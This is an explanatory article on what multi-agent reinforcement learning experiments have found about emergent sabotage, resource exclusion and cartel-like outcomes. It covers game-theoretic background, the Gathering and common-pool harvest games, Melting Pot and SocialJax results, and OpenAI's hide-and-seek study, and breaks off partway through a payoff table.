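# Sabotage, exclusion and cartels among learning agents: what multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments have found

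## How these experiments work and what counts as a strategy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers use the method to build game-playing systems and to study how self-interested learners treat one another. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind set the usual form for studies of the second kind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They asked what social effects appear when every agent follows a particular learning rule, rather than what an agent ought to do.

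In some of the experiments reported since then, agents have removed rivals from a shared resource, locked away tools before an opponent could reach them, joined forces against a third player and held prices far above the competitive level. In most of these experiments, nobody programmed the behaviour or rewarded it directly. A pattern of play that arises this way in training is called an emergent strategy. To judge such results, a reader needs to know what kind of game the agents play, how they learn, and what game theory predicts for players with the agents' objectives.

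### The game

Nearly all of the experiments take place in a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The game has a set of states (every situation the environment can be in) and a set of actions for each agent. At every step the agents choose their actions simultaneously. The current state and the combined actions determine the probability of each next state and each agent's reward, which is calculated by that agent's own reward function. "Markov" means that, given the present state, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

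Each agent has its own reward function, so one agent's gain can be another's loss, or both can gain together. Many games mix the two. Agents often see only part of the state, such as the area of a map around them. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes, and this rule may involve chance.

The agent's objective is the reward that the experimenters define and that training pushes it to maximise over time. Usually this is a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by d^t, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default. With that value, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, while at 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. Several strategies in this literature give up reward now for more later, so whether they are worth learning can depend on the discount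 factor.

### Two ways of learning

In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + d · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent receives after acting, and s′ is the state it reaches. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in that state, according to the agent's current estimates. The reward plus the discounted value of that best next action gives a new estimate of what the original action was worth. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to its old estimate in one update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small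 probability it acts at random, because it can only learn about actions it tries.

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the rule to a corridor of three squares where only the step out of the last square earns a reward, which is 1. With α at 1 and d at 0.9, the agent learns in the first episode that this final step is worth 1. In the second episode the step before it gets a value of 0.9, and in the third the step before that gets 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward in this way, so an action that earns no immediate reward can come to rank above one that does. If knocking out a rival leads to states in which food is easier to collect, the value of those states spreads back to knocking out the rival, even if the reward function doesn't mention that action.

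A table of estimates works for small problems, such as a pricing game with a few dozen price levels. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table and trains on stored batches of past experience. Leibo and colleagues used agents of this type, called deep Q-networks.

Policy-gradient training drops the table of values as the basis for choosing and adjusts the policy itself. The policy is typically a neural network with adjustable numbers, θ, that outputs a probability for each action. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent plays an episode and then changes θ, for each action it took, by an amount proportional to

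G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action, the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely, and G is the discounted reward that followed. Actions that preceded a lot of reward become more probable. The procedure is noisy, because an action gets credit for everything that came after it, good luck included. Most practical versions therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the agent could have expected anyway, and so reinforce only what turned out better than usual. Actor-critic methods train a second component, the critic, to supply that baseline. Most reinforcement learning of language models belongs to the policy-gradient family as well.

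Plain Q-learning settles on one best action per state, while a policy-gradient agent can learn to randomise. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, randomising is the only way to avoid being exploited.

### Learning beside other learners

*A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Q-learning as a method for a single agent in an environment whose rules don't change. Such an agent provably finds the best policy if it stores its value estimates in a table, lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace, and tries every action in every state infinitely often. This guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is learning in the same environment.

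The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. But what happens after an agent acts depends on what the others do, and the others are changing their policies too. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but not once the opponent has learned to stop playing rock, even though the rules haven't changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected reward can rise or fall while its own policy stays fixed, purely because the others have updated theirs.

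Leibo and colleagues did not see this as a defect for their purposes. They argued that real social environments shift in the same way, so a descriptive model should too. They also described independence as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents don't reason about how the others learn. That is a fair defence, but it makes results harder to interpret. When independent learners settle into a pattern, it may reflect the incentives of the game or the way the particular algorithm learned in a changing environment. Telling these apart takes extra work, and not every experiment does it.

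The benchmark for incentives is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) cites a 1964 proof by Fink that every Markov game with discounted rewards has at least one equilibrium. A game can have many, and some leave every player worse off than another set of policies would. Learners do not reliably find one. Murphy's overview explains that even in games with two players and two actions, agents that each follow their own reward gradient may cycle forever, but if their policies do converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium.

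Self-play is the other common arrangement. According to Maisonhaute and colleagues, some researchers use the term whenever all agents run the same learning algorithm, and others only when an agent plays against itself. The narrower sense is the useful one here. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, in which agents interact with copies or past versions of themselves. An agent in self-play always faces an opponent of about its own strength, so it keeps meeting problems it can just about solve. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results, Dharna, Lu and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, describing how millions of small discoveries accumulate until the system plays in ways no human had thought of. In games like chess and Go, where one side's win is the other's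 loss and nothing is hidden, researchers can prove that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium. In games with hidden information or mixed interests, it may cycle instead, and it can produce policies that a new opponent beats easily.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Many of the later cases are variations on one small game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

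| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, those payoffs are 1 and 0. So defection is better whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

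Leibo and colleagues use a standard set of inequalities to say when a game has this kind of conflict in it. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation R (here 3), for mutual defection P (1), for cooperating with a defector S (0), and for defecting on a cooperator T (4). The game is a social dilemma when

- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
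- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0) has only greed, because a player does best by defecting against a cooperator but cooperating with a defector. Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, S = 0, P = 1) has only fear, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect.

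In a Markov game, there is usually no single action that counts as defecting. An agent moves around, collects things and perhaps fires at another agent, so cooperation describes its whole policy and is often a matter of degree. Leibo and colleagues therefore measure a tendency in each policy and use a cut-off they choose to classify the policy as cooperative or defecting. They then play these policies against each other to estimate the payoffs R, P, S and T.

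Repetition changes the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two players meet round after round with no known last round, and each follows this rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps to the rule earns 3 every round, which with discounting comes to 3/(1−d). A player who defects today earns 4 now and then 1 in every later round, a total of 4 + d/(1−d). Cooperation holds when

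3/(1−d) ≥ 4 + d/(1−d)

Multiplying through by 1−d gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, so d must be at least 1/3. Defection is worth more than cooperation at d = 0.2 (4.25 against 3.75), but cooperation is worth far more at d = 0.99 (300 against 103).

Retaliation need not last forever. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, has the same threshold with these payoffs. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 4 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it gains only if 4 is more than 3 + 3d. Both rules require memory. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that cannot observe past moves cannot respond to a defection, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The experimenter's choice of what agents observe, such as whether a pricing algorithm sees its rival's last price, therefore affects whether they can sustain cooperation. It also matters whether the players know which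 round is the last. If they do, they will defect in it, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

The general result is known as the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Under this theorem, almost any division of payoffs can persist as an equilibrium if players are patient enough and can observe one another's behaviour, provided that the game can produce that division and each player gets more than it could secure with all the others working against it. In the game above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Full cooperation is therefore sustainable, but so is an arrangement in which one player always cooperates while the other defects every second round. The player who always cooperates averages 1.5 a round, which is less than the other's 3.5 but still more than the 1 it could secure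 by defecting.

The theorem is a weak guide to what learning agents will do because it allows competitive prices, monopoly prices and most prices in between. It also shows only which equilibria exist, not whether a trial-and-error learner would ever reach one.

### Names for the behaviour

Sabotage is any action that lowers another agent's performance, whether or not it directly rewards the actor. This definition is broad, because when agents compete for a fixed supply, almost any gain by one leaves less for the others. The clearest cases are actions that benefit the actor only through the harm they cause. Preemptive exclusion is narrower and means denying a rival a resource, place or tool before the rival can use it, so taking a tool back after an attack does not count.

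A cartel outcome is a set of prices, bids or orders close to those that would maximise the agents' joint profit, whatever strategies produce them. An enforced cartel is a cartel outcome in which other agents respond to deviation in a way that makes it unprofitable. Two programs that cooperate unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma would produce a cartel outcome without enforcement, and a defector that replaced either one would earn 4 every round. Two programs that play tit-for-tat would also earn 3 each every round, so the payoffs alone could not distinguish the two pairs, but a defector that replaced one of the tit-for-tat programs would gain nothing in the long run if d were above 1/3.

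### Three grades of evidence

Outcomes such as a final score, a win rate or an average price are easy to measure, but they are the weakest evidence for a strategy because many mechanisms can produce the same outcome. High prices might depend on the threat of retaliation, or they might persist because each algorithm tried undercutting early on, when it happened to earn low profits, and has rarely tried it since.

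A better measure is how often agents do a particular thing, and how that frequency changes when the experimenters change the game. In Gathering, a fruit-collecting game, Leibo and colleagues counted how often agents fired a beam that could knock the other player out, adjusted for the time both were in play. If such a count rises when the action becomes more useful and falls when it becomes less useful, chance and clumsiness are poor explanations. Researchers still have to choose which action to count, and a high count does not show what the other agent's reaction contributes.

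The strongest evidence in regular use comes from a deviation test, in which experimenters force one trained agent to break the pattern and measure how the others respond. This is the main test in the pricing experiments. Suppose one agent in a prisoner's dilemma is forced to defect for a single round and then plays as trained. If its partner keeps cooperating, the deviator gains 1 and nothing was enforcing the cooperation. If the partner defects once in reply while the deviator has gone back to cooperating, the deviator loses 3 in the next round. With a discount factor of d, its net loss is 3d − 1, which is positive when d is above 1/3. To show enforcement, the partner's response must therefore be large enough to wipe out the deviator's gain. The response should also recur across separate training runs, because a forced move can push agents into situations they seldom met in training, where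 their responses may be close to arbitrary.

Even a clean result on that test is not direct evidence of intent. "Sabotage", "punishment" and "cartel" usually imply intent when applied to people, but in these experiments they describe effects. A Q-learning agent can learn to fire at a rival because firing in such situations was followed by more reward. It need not represent the rival as a rival, or as anything more than some coloured pixels. Leibo and colleagues limited their model to the part of cooperative behaviour that arises "by habit" rather than from conscious deliberation. The behaviour can do just as much damage whether or not it is intended. Showing that an agent intended the harm would require further evidence, such as signs that it predicts the effect on the other agent and chooses its action because of that prediction.

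## Removing rivals from a shared resource: Gathering and the common-pool harvest

In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a small grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back a fixed number of steps after it is collected. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice ("tagged") is removed from the game for a fixed time. Firing and being hit don't directly change either agent's reward, so the only reason to use the beam is to compete for apples.

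Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to grow back, which determines how scarce they are. They also varied how long a tagged agent stays out, which determines how long its rival has the apples to itself.

The agents were independent deep Q-networks. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units and estimated the value of eight actions: stepping in four directions, rotating in two, firing and standing still. An agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Its actions were all random at first, and the random share fell to 10 percent during training. Training ran for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000.

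Agents used the beam at a higher rate, adjusted for the time both were in play, when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

### When tagging pays

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why scarcity and removal time should matter. Suppose the map has 10 apple sites and an agent can pick up at most one apple every two steps. Lining up the rival and hitting it twice takes 10 steps, during which the shooter collects nothing. The rival then stays out for 50 steps.

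| | Scarce: apples return after 100 steps | Abundant: apples return after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per step for each agent when both collect | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Apples per step for one agent alone | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Apples lost while aiming | 0.5 | 5 |
| Extra apples during the rival's absence | 2.5 | 0 |
| Net result of tagging | +2 | −5 |

When apples are scarce, ten sites together supply only a tenth of an apple per step, and removing the rival doubles the shooter's share. When apples are abundant, each agent already collects as fast as it can move, so removing the rival gains the shooter nothing and wastes the time spent aiming. In the scarce case, the shooter breaks even if the rival is gone for 10 steps. If the rival came back after 5, the shooter would gain a quarter of an apple and lose half of one.

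The calculation ignores the possibility that a rival dodges or shoots back, but it predicts the same pattern as the experiment. The beam counts are therefore reasonably good evidence that the agents learned to fire because firing got them more apples.

### Reducing the game to a payoff table

To test whether Gathering is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues used empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates a small payoff table by simulation. Policies trained with plentiful apples and short removal seldom fired, and the researchers called these cooperators. They called policies trained with scarce apples and long removal defectors. For each combination of apple supply and removal time, they repeatedly drew a cooperating and a defecting policy for each player and played the possible pairings, one episode at a time. They estimated the four payoffs R, P, S and T from the average rewards.

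At some settings the resulting payoff table was not a social dilemma. When it did satisfy the social dilemma inequalities, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, where both greed and fear give agents reasons to be aggressive. The greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival can take all the apples. The fear arises because a peaceful agent never gets time alone with the apples when its rival is aggressive. If it fires back, the two tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone and the agent earns more reward than it would by staying peaceful.

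A table like this compares ready-made policies and doesn't show that a learner would arrive at either of them. "Cooperator" is also too generous a label for some of these policies. An agent trained where apples were plentiful had little reason to fire, so it may be peaceful when apples are scarce more because it never learned how to fire than out of restraint.

### Wolfpack and the size of the network

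In Wolfpack, the second game in the same paper, two agents (wolves) chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can better defend a carcass from scavengers. Cooperation here means hunting together, and Leibo and colleagues measured it by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This number rose with the size of the bonus for capturing together and with the capture radius. In some runs the wolves met first and then hunted as a pair, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it.

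The payoff tables for Wolfpack included prisoner's dilemmas, as in Gathering, along with games of Chicken and Stag Hunt at other settings. At some settings, then, the two games look the same once reduced to a table. Leibo and colleagues next changed the agents instead of the environment, to see whether the effects would also be the same in both games. They varied the discount factor, the size of the stored batch of past experience each agent trained on, and the number of units in the network.

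A higher discount factor led to more defection in both games. This makes sense in Gathering, because an agent gives up apples while it aims and collects extra ones later, while its rival is gone. In the scarce case worked out above, tagging gains about 1.3 apples in discounted value at a discount factor of 0.99 and loses about 0.15 at 0.9. When apples were very abundant, even the more patient agents did not learn to fire. The Wolfpack result is harder to explain. Waiting for a partner also means giving up reward now for more later, so one might have expected patient wolves to hunt together more.

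Larger batches of experience reduced defection in both Gathering and Wolfpack. Wolves with more experience of each other had more chance to learn to coordinate. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, extra experience helps an agent avoid the beam more than it helps the other agent aim it.

Only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to a difference in which skill is harder to learn. In Gathering, aggression is harder because it requires hitting a moving rival, while collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on what the other agent does. A small network may therefore learn to collect apples but fail to learn to hit its rival. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because a wolf has to respond to its partner, which it can ignore when hunting alone.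 The payoff table doesn't include how hard each skill is to learn, so it would not have indicated whether a larger network would make agents more or less cooperative.

The same explanation is also a reason not to treat beam use as a plain measure of incentives. A small network may rarely fire because firing is unprofitable or because it never learned to aim. The batch-size result has a similar problem, because firing becomes less profitable when a rival gets better at dodging, even if the supply of apples and the length of removal stay the same. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, presents the trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics. That comparison fits the response to scarcity better than the response to network size, since a fully rational agent would not miss a profitable strategy because it had too few hidden units.

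The objection is weaker against the main result. Aiming at a rival is about equally hard however long a hit removes it, yet agents fired more when removal lasted longer. Difficulty could still contribute indirectly, because a longer absence gives agents a stronger reward signal to learn from. But the signal is stronger because tagging is worth more, so the effect of removal time is still good evidence of an incentive.

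### A resource that can run out

In Gathering, apples always grow back, so the agents can fight over the harvest but cannot destroy it. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) removed the guarantee of regrowth, so the agents could destroy the resource. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, is difficult to keep anyone out of, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest.

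In their game, the chance that an apple grows back at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of its site. The chance is 10 percent with more than four nearby, 5 percent with three or four, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none. Once agents pick a patch clean, it stays empty until the episode ends. An agent alone in a patch would lose by taking the last apple, because it would give up all the later ones, but if other agents are around, one of them will probably take that apple anyway.

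Twelve agents learned independently, using the same kind of Q-network as in Gathering. Each had a beam, and this time a single hit removed another agent for 25 steps. As before, a hit carried no direct reward or penalty. Perolat and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments on human groups, in which a participant could pay a fee to fine somebody else. In their version, the shooter loses time it could have spent collecting apples, and the target misses apples while it is out.

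No single score describes how a group like this is doing, so they used four:

- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play at each step, meaning those not serving a time-out.

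For N agents with total rewards R₁ to R_N, the equality score is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where the double sum adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. It equals 1 when everyone earns the same. If one of twelve agents collected everything, it would be one twelfth. The sustainability score is easy to read too. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a steady harvest gives a score of about 500, while a group that harvests steadily but exhausts the apples halfway through scores about 250.

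Before studying groups, Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map. It learned to harvest at close to the best possible rate without destroying its supply. This control shows that the algorithm can learn restraint when the agent keeps the benefit.

### From plenty to collapse and back

With the full group on an open map, training went through three phases. The first lasted about 900 episodes, and apples stayed plentiful throughout. The agents wandered at random at first, then gradually learned to head for the denser patches. Firing brought them no benefit, so they soon stopped, and the peace score rose. Efficiency was close to the highest level it ever reached, mainly because the agents were still too unskilled at harvesting to deplete the apples much.

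The agents then became so good at collecting apples that, from about episode 900, none were left by halfway through an episode and none could grow. Each agent had improved at the task as its own reward defined it, but all of them were worse off. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when every agent was acting at random.

Recovery began at around episode 1,500, driven by agents tagging one another. They first learned to do this when apples were very scarce, as the Gathering results would suggest, but over time they increasingly did it when apples were less scarce too. The peace score fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability eventually climbed slightly above their starting levels. By then, the apples lasted through the whole episode.

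Perolat and colleagues suggest that tagging reduces the number of agents harvesting at any one time, which gives apples time to regrow. Keeping an average of three of the twelve agents out of play for 1,000 steps would take 120 successful tags, because each tag lasts only 25 steps.

The researchers also ran the experiment with the beam disabled. The agents then frequently exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, and the final sustainability score was considerably lower. This is stronger evidence than the timing of the recovery alone, because disabling the beam removed the suspected cause and most of the effect disappeared. But it doesn't show exactly how tagging helped. The beam may have protected the apples only by taking agents out of play, or it may also have kept them away from particular patches.

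Conservation was a side effect, since no agent's reward depended on the health of the apple stock. An agent that tagged a neighbour got more apples over the next 25 steps, and everyone else benefited because many agents were tagging at once. Tagging counts as sabotage in this literature, but here the group did better with a good deal of it than with none.

Agents still tagged one another more than was good for the group. For games with many players, Perolat and colleagues replaced the two-by-two payoff table with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots the average return from each of two choices against the number of players making one of them. Here the choices were policies that tagged and policies that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers regardless of how many there were of each, so the only equilibrium in this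 reduced game was for everyone to tag. But the total return was highest when seven agents did not tag.

The diagrams also show how much incentives can change as agents become more skilled, even when the rules of the game stay the same. After 500 episodes, turning one tagger into a non-tagger lowered every other agent's returns. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents were non-taggers, the same switch raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. A plausible explanation is that the taggers had by then secured apples that the non-taggers could not reach, leaving the non-taggers to compete for the rest.

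### Holding territory

Economists have long argued that a user with exclusive access to a resource has a reason to look after it. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether it would establish exclusive access on its own. That agent learned to occupy one part of the map and drive the others out. It covered less ground than they did but collected more apples, because it harvested its area slowly enough for apples to regrow. The other eleven generally exhausted the apples in the rest of the map.

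This is a clear case of preemptive exclusion, since the tagger kept rivals away from apples the rivals had not yet taken. But it arose only after the experimenters gave one agent alone the ability to tag others. Perolat and colleagues say they had to give an agent an advantage for it to have a chance of excluding others.

A further experiment gave every agent the beam again and varied the map instead. The first three maps had the same apples in the same places but different walls. On the first, walls divided the area into regions with one entrance each. On the second, each region had three entrances, and the third had no inner walls. A fourth map kept the single entrances but had denser apples in one corner, so the apples there regrew faster.

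Inequality was greatest on maps where agents could most easily exclude others. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. To find out whether this lead lasted, Perolat and colleagues picked the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its reward through the rest of training. The other agents eventually caught up on the map with equal regions, but never did on the map with one rich corner. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, no agent gained such an early advantage.

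All the agents had the same abilities, algorithm and objective, so the inequality came from the layout of the map and from which agent happened to learn first. Three of the maps differed only in their walls, which makes this one of the better-controlled results in the paper. Because luck helped decide the winner, someone who knew the agents' objectives could have predicted that a monopolist would emerge, but not which agent it would be.

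Human users of shared resources have also settled on territories. Perolat and colleagues point to lobster fisheries and to laboratory experiments in which participants playing a similar game divided the map among themselves. Unlike the agents, people in those settings can negotiate, form agreements and appeal to officials. The parallel suggests that some of the outcome may depend more on the structure of the resource than on sophisticated reasoning. It is weaker evidence that people and Q-learning agents come to form territories in the same way.

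### Later versions of the harvest game

Researchers have since built the harvest game into standard test suites. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best known of these, Melting Pot, which tests how agents trained together perform, with no further learning, among agents they have never met. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) counts more than 50 games and more than 250 such test scenarios in the expanded version, Melting Pot 2.0.

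Apples regrow more slowly in the Melting Pot version of the harvest game than in the original. The chance of regrowth is at most 2.5 percent per step, and it falls to 0.1 percent when only one apple remains nearby. At that rate, an apple would take 1,000 steps on average to regrow, which is a whole episode, compared with 100 steps under the rules Perolat and colleagues used. The game has three forms. Commons Harvest: Open has no inner walls, Commons Harvest: Closed puts apples in rooms that one agent can defend, and Commons Harvest: Partnership puts them in rooms that take two agents to defend.

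To estimate the best achievable score in each test, the Melting Pot researchers trained "exploiters", agents that learned directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps to maximise their own reward. In the Open version, the exploiters did not score highest. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to selfish reward-seeking in a game that requires cooperation.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduces a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its actions affect what others learn. In Melting Pot 2.0, five copies of an agent trained this way shared the Open map with two exploiters. The paper reports that the five copies averaged 1.63 on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 0 and a selfish baseline scores 1. That figure comes from the best of ten training runs, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, so a typical run may well do worse.

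Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of several Melting Pot games. They trained seven agents on each form of the harvest game with a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In one condition each agent received only its own reward, and in another every agent received the group's total. In intermediate conditions, agents passed part of their reward to the others. At a ratio of 0.25, for example, an agent's reward for an apple collected by another agent was a quarter of its reward for one it collected itself.

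| Average return | Own reward only | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Fully shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 342 |

When agents were trained on their own reward, an average of 0.9 to 1.7 apples remained on the map, compared with roughly 18 to 24 when they shared the reward fully. The apple stock collapsed under selfish training, with no sign of the later recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw.

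Several differences could explain this. Apples regrow more slowly in SocialJax, there are seven agents instead of twelve, and the learning algorithm belongs to a different family. The beam may also matter less, since Guo and colleagues describe a hit as making the target respawn and do not mention a 25-step time-out. They report no figures on how often agents fired, so their results don't directly test whether tagging can rescue a shared stock. The results do show that selfish learners in a harvest game can't be relied on to recover, with or without conflict. The recovery in the 2017 experiment is best treated as a real result for that environment.

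Walls barely raised the return under purely individual reward, from 67 in the Open version to 71 in the Closed one. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because Perolat and colleagues reported how unequal the harvest was on their walled maps, not how large it was. But it suggests that giving selfish learners defensible rooms is not enough to make them defend those rooms well. Walls made a large difference once agents had some stake in one another's harvest. At a ratio of 0.25, the return was 191 in the Closed version and only 70 in the Open one.

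Guo and colleagues then mixed agents from the two extreme conditions, treating those trained on the shared reward as cooperators and those trained on their own reward as defectors. In all three versions, an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, but better by defecting if some of the others defected. These payoffs meet the fear condition for a social dilemma but not the greed condition, unlike the prisoner's dilemmas Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering. However, defecting here means overharvesting, whereas in Gathering it meant shooting.

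On the open map, a single defector was enough to ruin the harvest for the other six agents. It took the last apple in patch after patch, while the cooperators, which had learned to hold back when apples ran low, held back even more. In the Closed version, more than one defector was needed to ruin the harvest, because a defector that had emptied the first room still had to find the way into the second.

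## Locking away the opponent's tools: hide-and-seek

In the common-pool harvest, the agent with the only beam drove its rivals away from the apples. Agents can also exclude a rival before the rival is able to move. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The hiding team learned to lock up ramps and boxes that the seeking team would otherwise have used to reach it.

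### The rules that make exclusion possible

The arena contains fixed walls and movable boxes and ramps. *SRL* (2023), which later trained agents in the same environment, lists one to three agents on each side, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, turn, grab objects and lock them in place. They see other agents and objects only when these are in front of them and in their line of sight.

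A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, each hider receives 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers receive the opposite. The only other term in the reward is a penalty for going too far outside the play area, so agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

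Both teams can lock objects, but only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The hiders can move for 96 steps before the seekers can, and whatever they lock in that time stays in place for the rest of the game. A locked ramp would only delay the seekers if they could unlock it, and the hiders would have to race them to each ramp if both teams started moving together. The head start gives the hiders an advantage comparable to that of the exclusive beam in the harvest game.

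Baker and colleagues trained the agents through self-play with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each agent acted independently, using its own observations and memory of the game. Agents receive no reward during the preparation phase, so training can reinforce a hider's actions in that phase only through later rewards.

### Six stages of play

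The agents went through six stages. Baker and colleagues give the timing of the first five. The timing of the sixth comes from *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, a Quanta Magazine article based partly on interviews with the team.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | Early training |
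| Forts | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers take a ramp to the fort and climb over the wall | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes, including those they don't need | 458 million |

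Ramp defence is a clear case of preemptive exclusion. The hiders have no use for the ramps at the edge of the arena, and moving them takes time that could go into building the fort. This work helps the hiders only because it stops the seekers from bringing a ramp to the wall later.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But agents can still climb a locked ramp, even though they can't move it. The seekers learned to bring an unlocked box to the ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box, which is too tall to climb from the ground. They then rode the box to the fort and looked over the wall or dropped inside.

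Agents can ride boxes because the simulator lets them move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground. If an agent grabs the box it is standing on and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it. Baker told Quanta Magazine that this surprised the researchers, though the first four stages had not.

In surf defence, the hiders denied the seekers boxes as well as ramps. They locked every box before building their shelter, so the seekers had nothing to ride. According to a footnote in the paper, however, the hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to do this. Apparently the defence was incomplete, or the seekers kept improving in other ways.

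### Why each stage creates the next

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that get harder as the learner improves. In hide-and-seek, this sequence arose without anyone designing it, because each team's progress changed the task facing the other team. Researchers call this kind of curriculum an autocurriculum.

An invented payoff table shows how this can work. Each number is a hider's total reward over the 144 scored steps, so lower is better for the seekers.

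| | Seekers chase | Seekers carry a ramp | Seekers surf |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiders run** | −60 | −50 | −40 |
| **Hiders build a fort** | 130 | −40 | −20 |
| **Fort, ramps locked** | 120 | 120 | −30 |
| **Fort, ramps and all boxes locked** | 110 | 110 | 110 |

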